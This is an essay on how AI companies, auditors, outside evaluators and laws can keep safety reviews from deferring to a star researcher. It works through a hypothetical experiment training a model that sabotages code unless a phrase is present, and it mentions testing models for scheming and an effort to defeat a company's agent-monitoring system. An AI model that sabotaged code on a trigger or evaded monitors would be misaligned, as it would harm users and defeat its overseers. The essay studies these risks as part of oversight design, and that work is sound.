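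The reviewers meet on Friday, and Sofia speaks first. Ruth joins halfway through and explains the crashes so convincingly that Ines begins to waver. Ines might have dropped her objection if she hadn't already put it in writing. Marta only has to decide whether Ines's doubt justifies three more days, not who is right, and she orders the tests.

Ines runs the 600 tests herself with her own code, and the model behaves normally in all of them. If it sabotaged code 1.5% of the time, as the crashed tests suggested, the chance of 600 clean results would be 0.985^600, or about one in 8,700, so Ruth was almost certainly right about the crashes.

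The objection was still useful. Even after 600 clean tests, the sabotage rate could be as high as about 0.5% (at 95% confidence), and the large model will write a lot of code. Karl designed the containment on the assumption that the model was harmless without the phrase, so Marta has him change it so that none of the model's code can leave the isolated computers. Ines can now also run the tests without Ruth.

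Marta then approves the experiment with a stopping condition. Staff will run 600 tests without the phrase at each of 20 points during training, and she must decide how many reports of sabotage should halt the run. Suppose the software wrongly reports sabotage once in every 10,000 tests. If a single report halts the run, the chance of at least one false stop is about 70%. If halting requires two reports in the same batch of 600, the chance falls to about 3%. A model that really sabotages code 1.5% of the time would still almost certainly be caught at the first check. Marta chooses two. The engineer on duty can halt the run without asking Ruth, and only Marta can restart it, after hearing from Ines.

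If Marta had approved the plan on Friday without the extra tests, Ines could have sent her objection and Marta's written reasons to the chief executive. The chief executive might well have rejected the objection too, and this particular experiment would probably have done no harm.

### What companies might object to

The first difficulty is that the example depended on Ines, who understood the method and didn't work for Ruth. If both of the colleagues who understood it had worked for Ruth, the company could have moved one of them to another manager and promised that Ruth would have no say in their future pay. It could also have limited Ruth to a smaller model until someone else had learned the method, which might take months. Much reviewing doesn't need rare expertise, however. Any careful person with access to the records could have noticed that 600 tests were missing. But if only Ruth could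 recognise a subtle flaw in the training method, none of these procedures would find it.

The review took eight working days instead of an afternoon, so delay is a fair complaint. A company that runs 200 experiments a year and adds seven days to each would lose 1,400 working days of research. If it reserved the full procedure for the ten most dangerous experiments, it would lose 70. Someone other than the project lead would then have to decide which experiments count as dangerous, because leads would probably exempt their own. The quickest measures, such as written judgements before a meeting, could apply to all 200. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, so a leading company can evidently survive a delay of eight days.

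Ines's objection was a false alarm, and most objections to a competent researcher's plans probably will be. False alarms matter less if the company usually responds to an objection by running a quick test instead of cancelling the plan. It could also keep a record of how objections turn out, to learn whether its reviewers are too cautious or too easily satisfied. But reviewers will seldom be sure that an objection is right, and if managers use the record to judge them individually, people like Ines will learn to object only when they are sure.

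The last worry is that Ruth will leave for a company that lets her start on Tuesday. No study appears to have measured how often strict review drives researchers away. Weak safety practices can also drive people away, as when Jan Leike and David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, but someone who wants more caution in general may still resent a check on their own work. Applying the same rules to every dangerous project should make them feel less like a personal insult. Once Ines can run the tests, the company loses less if Ruth goes, so it has less reason to give in when she threatens to leave. Ruth could still run the same experiment at a competitor with no review, and no company's internal procedures can prevent that.

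## What can auditors, boards, outside evaluators and the law add?

People outside a review can best counter deference when they collect their own evidence and report to someone the project lead can't influence. Ruth's plan to train a model that sabotages code got a fair review because Marta, the vice-president in charge, insisted on one. If Marta had let Ruth choose the reviewers and summarise their views, nobody above Marta would have known. An auditor, a director or an outside evaluator might have found out, but few of them could have stopped the experiment.

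| Check | What it can see | Whom it answers to | Can it stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Any company record, if the board insists | The board | No, but the board can act on its findings |
| Board safety committee | What executives, auditors and advisers bring to it | The full board | Yes, where the company's rules say so, as at OpenAI |
| Outside evaluator | What the company agrees to share | Its own organisation, and readers if it can publish | No |
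| Regulator | Published policies, incident reports and anything else the law entitles it to | The government | Seldom, though it can often impose fines |
| Whistleblower | What they come across in their own job | Nobody, but they need someone to act on the report | No |

### Auditing the review itself

An internal audit unit is part of the company but reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. Banks and listed companies have had such units for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a unit might do at an AI developer.

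Gomez and colleagues divide auditors' work into three layers. Auditors can examine a model, for instance by checking whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves. They can examine the systems around the model, such as logs, access controls and incident response. Or they can examine governance, meaning who has the authority to decide, whether objections reach that person and who can override a safeguard. Relying on judgement rather than measurement, the team rates governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, with findings that stay valid the longest. The team adds that model audits need scarce specialists and that their results go out of date as people discover new ways around a model's safeguards.

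Deference is mostly a governance problem, so a governance audit, the cheapest kind, is also the most relevant. Without needing to know whether the model was safe, an auditor looking at Ruth's experiment could ask who picked the reviewers, whether they got the test records from the storage system or from Ruth, and what happened to Ines's objection. She could then ask the same about the last 20 approvals. However, a governance audit on its own might find 20 correctly completed forms and miss that nobody had opened the test records, so somebody also has to check the evidence behind a few of the approvals.

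That makes access important. Gomez and colleagues list four kinds of information an auditor might see: policies and organisation charts; internal reports; staff interviews and incident records; and code, logs and test results. Policies describe how a review ought to work, so an auditor who sees only policies will learn little about deference. Interviews and logs are more useful, but they contain secrets that a competitor or hacker would want. A company can limit the danger by giving auditors access for a fixed period, or by letting them read the most sensitive material only in a controlled room.

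Choosing who does the audit involves a similar compromise. Employees can see secrets at less risk, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm is more independent but harder to trust with the code. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists when needed. The specialist who understands Ruth's method may well be her former colleague, so the audit executive would have to ask about that too.

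Audits could happen yearly, every few months, after a particular event or continuously. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen only once for every three releases. An experiment like Ruth's might begin and end between two audits. Continuous auditing suits such work better. For example, software could alert the auditors whenever a training run starts before its reviewers have filed their written judgements.

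This is a proposed design, and no study seems to have tested internal audit at a frontier AI company. Gomez and colleagues also repeat a warning from Jonas Schuett, who earlier proposed internal audit for AI developers, that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company still led by its founders. A founder who is also a star researcher would be especially awkward to audit.

### What twelve companies had promised

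Few AI companies had committed to anything like this by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also 0%, although Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

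Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. On governance alone it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. So a typical company could greatly improve its governance by copying promises that competitors have already made.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Large listed companies generally have internal auditors even if their AI policies don't mention them, though those auditors may never have looked at an AI experiment. Companies can also fail to keep detailed promises. Some of the documents, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, have changed since they were scored. No one appears to have scored all twelve companies again on the same criteria, so the figures describe 2025 and may be unfair to a company that has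 improved.

### Getting information to a board

A board can stop work, but it usually knows less about the work than anyone else involved. OpenAI's outside directors had this problem in 2023. Internal audit gives directors information that doesn't pass through the chief executive. A board can also ask outsiders for a second opinion, but it has to decide to do so. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but hadn't, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

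Boards hear least about models that only staff use, because there is no launch to approve. For this stage, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Internal Deployment Team to do the operating work and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise it. Together they would monitor how staff use a model, review decisions about that use, and enforce the company's rules on who may use it and for what. The company would also test a model for scheming before staff could use it, and share what it knows about the model's abilities with selected employees and government agencies.

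Keeping the two bodies separate would help if the team contained people who needed the model for their own research. A star researcher who wanted wider access would have to convince a board with no project of its own, as well as colleagues who might want it too. But the board would still get most of its information from the team. If only one engineer on the team could read the monitoring data, the company would have moved its key-person dependence from the research group to the safety group.

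### An outside review of a risk report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The models had become too good for most of the company's tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff about whether Opus 4.6 could soon do the job of an entry-level researcher.

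METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about seven weeks examining this argument. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied the survey questions, details of how it had followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring of the pace of research. The reviewers could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. They also used unpublished material from an earlier review.

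The survey was weak evidence. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at one in a thousand. Staff were also told in the survey's opening lines that the company would use it to help rule out a higher risk level.

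Five of the 16 had at first given more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result, since people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. No star researcher was involved, but a company that questions only the people who report danger will tend to end up with fewer such reports, whether or not those people were right.

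METR judged that the evidence in the report didn't justify the report's conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR's trust was informed, in a way that the trust of reviewers inside a company often can't be, because METR could say which evidence it had checked, which it had rejected and what else had persuaded it.

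The review had some effect, as Anthropic was expected to correct its sentence about the survey, and METR wrote an updated version of the review without that criticism. METR (2026) published both versions in May and advised readers to use the original. It also recommended that the survey have a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for respondents who thought the chance was below 1%. But the model was already on sale, so nothing METR found could have delayed its release. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It didn't veto or remove anything, but readers know about this right only because METR disclosed it.

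### Evaluators with a desk in the building

The terms of such reviews have improved, though unevenly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, none of which could block its publication, although METR warned that it hadn't designed the project to provide robust accountability. As late as October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could still have vetoed what they wrote.

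By then a different METR team had started work at Anthropic. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company gave six evaluators access much like an employee's and no longer had a veto over their conclusions. Anthropic kept the right to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks (roughly half a year of one person's time), held about 15 interviews and took no payment from Anthropic.

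Outside evaluators found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that readers of the company's public documents could not have found. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

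Readers can't fully check this either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. That is better than publishing nothing, but the public must still rely on METR's judgement, much as an internal reviewer relies on a star researcher's.

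### What the law requires

Laws already in force require large AI companies to publish safety policies and protect some whistleblowers. Independent audits are on the way in one American state. No American law yet places government evaluators inside a company.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty that bears on deference |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force | Give someone responsibility for independent assurance to the board |
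| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Protect safety staff who report serious dangers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act (US Congress) | Discussion draft | Accept government evaluators inside the company |

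The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Under its eighth commitment, a signatory must make somebody responsible for checking that its risk management works, and that person must report to the board or a similar body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company can choose internal auditors, outsiders or both. The Code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the riskiest models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field has so few experts.

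The Code is unusual in covering the culture around a review as well as its structure. Under it, companies should let staff challenge decisions about serious risks, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns count as one sign of a healthy culture. Such a survey would be more likely to show that staff are afraid to speak up than that they defer to a star researcher.

California's SB 53 has the most detailed whistleblower rules. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can address it. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, except for any director or officer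 a report accuses. A complaint about a star researcher who is also an executive can therefore reach the board without going through that researcher.

These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Ines would probably qualify while she was reviewing Ruth's plan, but an engineer from another team who noticed the same nine suspicious tests might not. The danger must also be extreme. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, and an ordinary doubt about an experiment falls well short of that. General Californian law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but running a poorly reviewed experiment isn't usually illegal.

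SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own published safety policy, including in its internal use of models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is hard to show that a company has broken its policy if every commitment is qualified by a phrase such as "where appropriate", so the law may reward vagueness. The fine is also small compared with the sums at stake, since a star researcher earns $1 million in less than two weeks on Epoch AI's rough figures.

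According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York's law will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither deadline helps much until the company recognises that an incident is happening. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI took a week to connect its own models with the break-in at Hugging Face.

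*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state. The requirement's effect on deference will depend on what the auditors check. If they only compare a company's conduct with its published policy, a company that never promised independent reviewers will pass without having any.

The proposals in Congress go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model. Approval at release would come too late for an experiment like Ruth's.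 In the meantime, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but the pledge is not law.

### How independent are the outsiders?

Outside evaluators can be deferential too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff, that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

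Money can create the same problem. Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models from inside. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet. Anthropic later said that a good evaluator can't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially, and Accenture doesn't obviously meet that standard.

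Even an evaluator with no such ties may see mostly what the company has prepared. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. If the interviewed employee had also been the company's main expert on the model, METR would have relied on the same person as everyone else.

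Relying on one evaluator across the industry also risks correlated error. If several companies have the same flaw in their safety tests, an evaluator whose method misses it at one will probably miss it at the others. METR has reviewed or tested models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. But an evaluator who has worked at several companies can notice that one of them does something the others have abandoned, which evaluators who each know only one company might miss.

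METR's defenders can fairly point out that it took no payment for its work at Anthropic and, with about $71 million in funding commitments announced in August 2026, doesn't need a company's fees to survive. It has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including the inadequate survey and the threshold that the company may have crossed. In both of its 2026 reviews of the risk from automated research, though, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low. That conclusion may have been correct, but two reviews are too few to show whether METR is a fair evaluator or a lenient one.

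Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators did a good job. A company would then find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Her argument applies equally well to a star researcher's memo. Anthropic's redactions weaken this argument more than the others, because outsiders can't assess an analysis when most of its best evidence is missing.

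Cotra also doubts that auditing is the right first step. She thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify, and that the field needs investigators who produce new evidence more than it needs inspectors. She is right about those scientific claims, but many claims about a review are already precise enough for an auditor to check, such as whether Ines saw the test records.

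Companies reasonably worry that every outsider with access is another way secrets could leak. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive. An evaluator working inside several companies would be a tempting target.

### Checks that need little from the star

Some checks would still work if Ruth refused to help. An evaluator who reads a risk report is probably reading her words, and one who interviews her relies on her directly. Evaluators with their own access to the company's systems need less from her, since they can run tests and choose which records to read. In October 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research finished a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, so they didn't have to take its designers' word that it worked. METR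 reports that they found several new weaknesses.

Whistleblower laws can work without the star researcher's cooperation, but only if somebody else knows enough to be worried. They are weakest where key-person dependence is greatest, because if the star is the only one who understands the danger, nobody else can report it. A regulator with legal powers can demand documents from a reluctant company, but not an explanation that only the star could write.

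Internal auditors can at least find out whether a safety review depends on one person. An auditor who knows nothing about training methods can list the tasks in a review, ask who can do each one, and then ask the second person named to do it. American bank regulators have long advised banks to make employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks away from work each year, partly because some frauds come to light when someone else handles the accounts. An AI company could do the same with its project leads. If a lead's deputy can't run the tests or say what result should stop the experiment while the lead is away, the board can learn about the dependence before the lead resigns.
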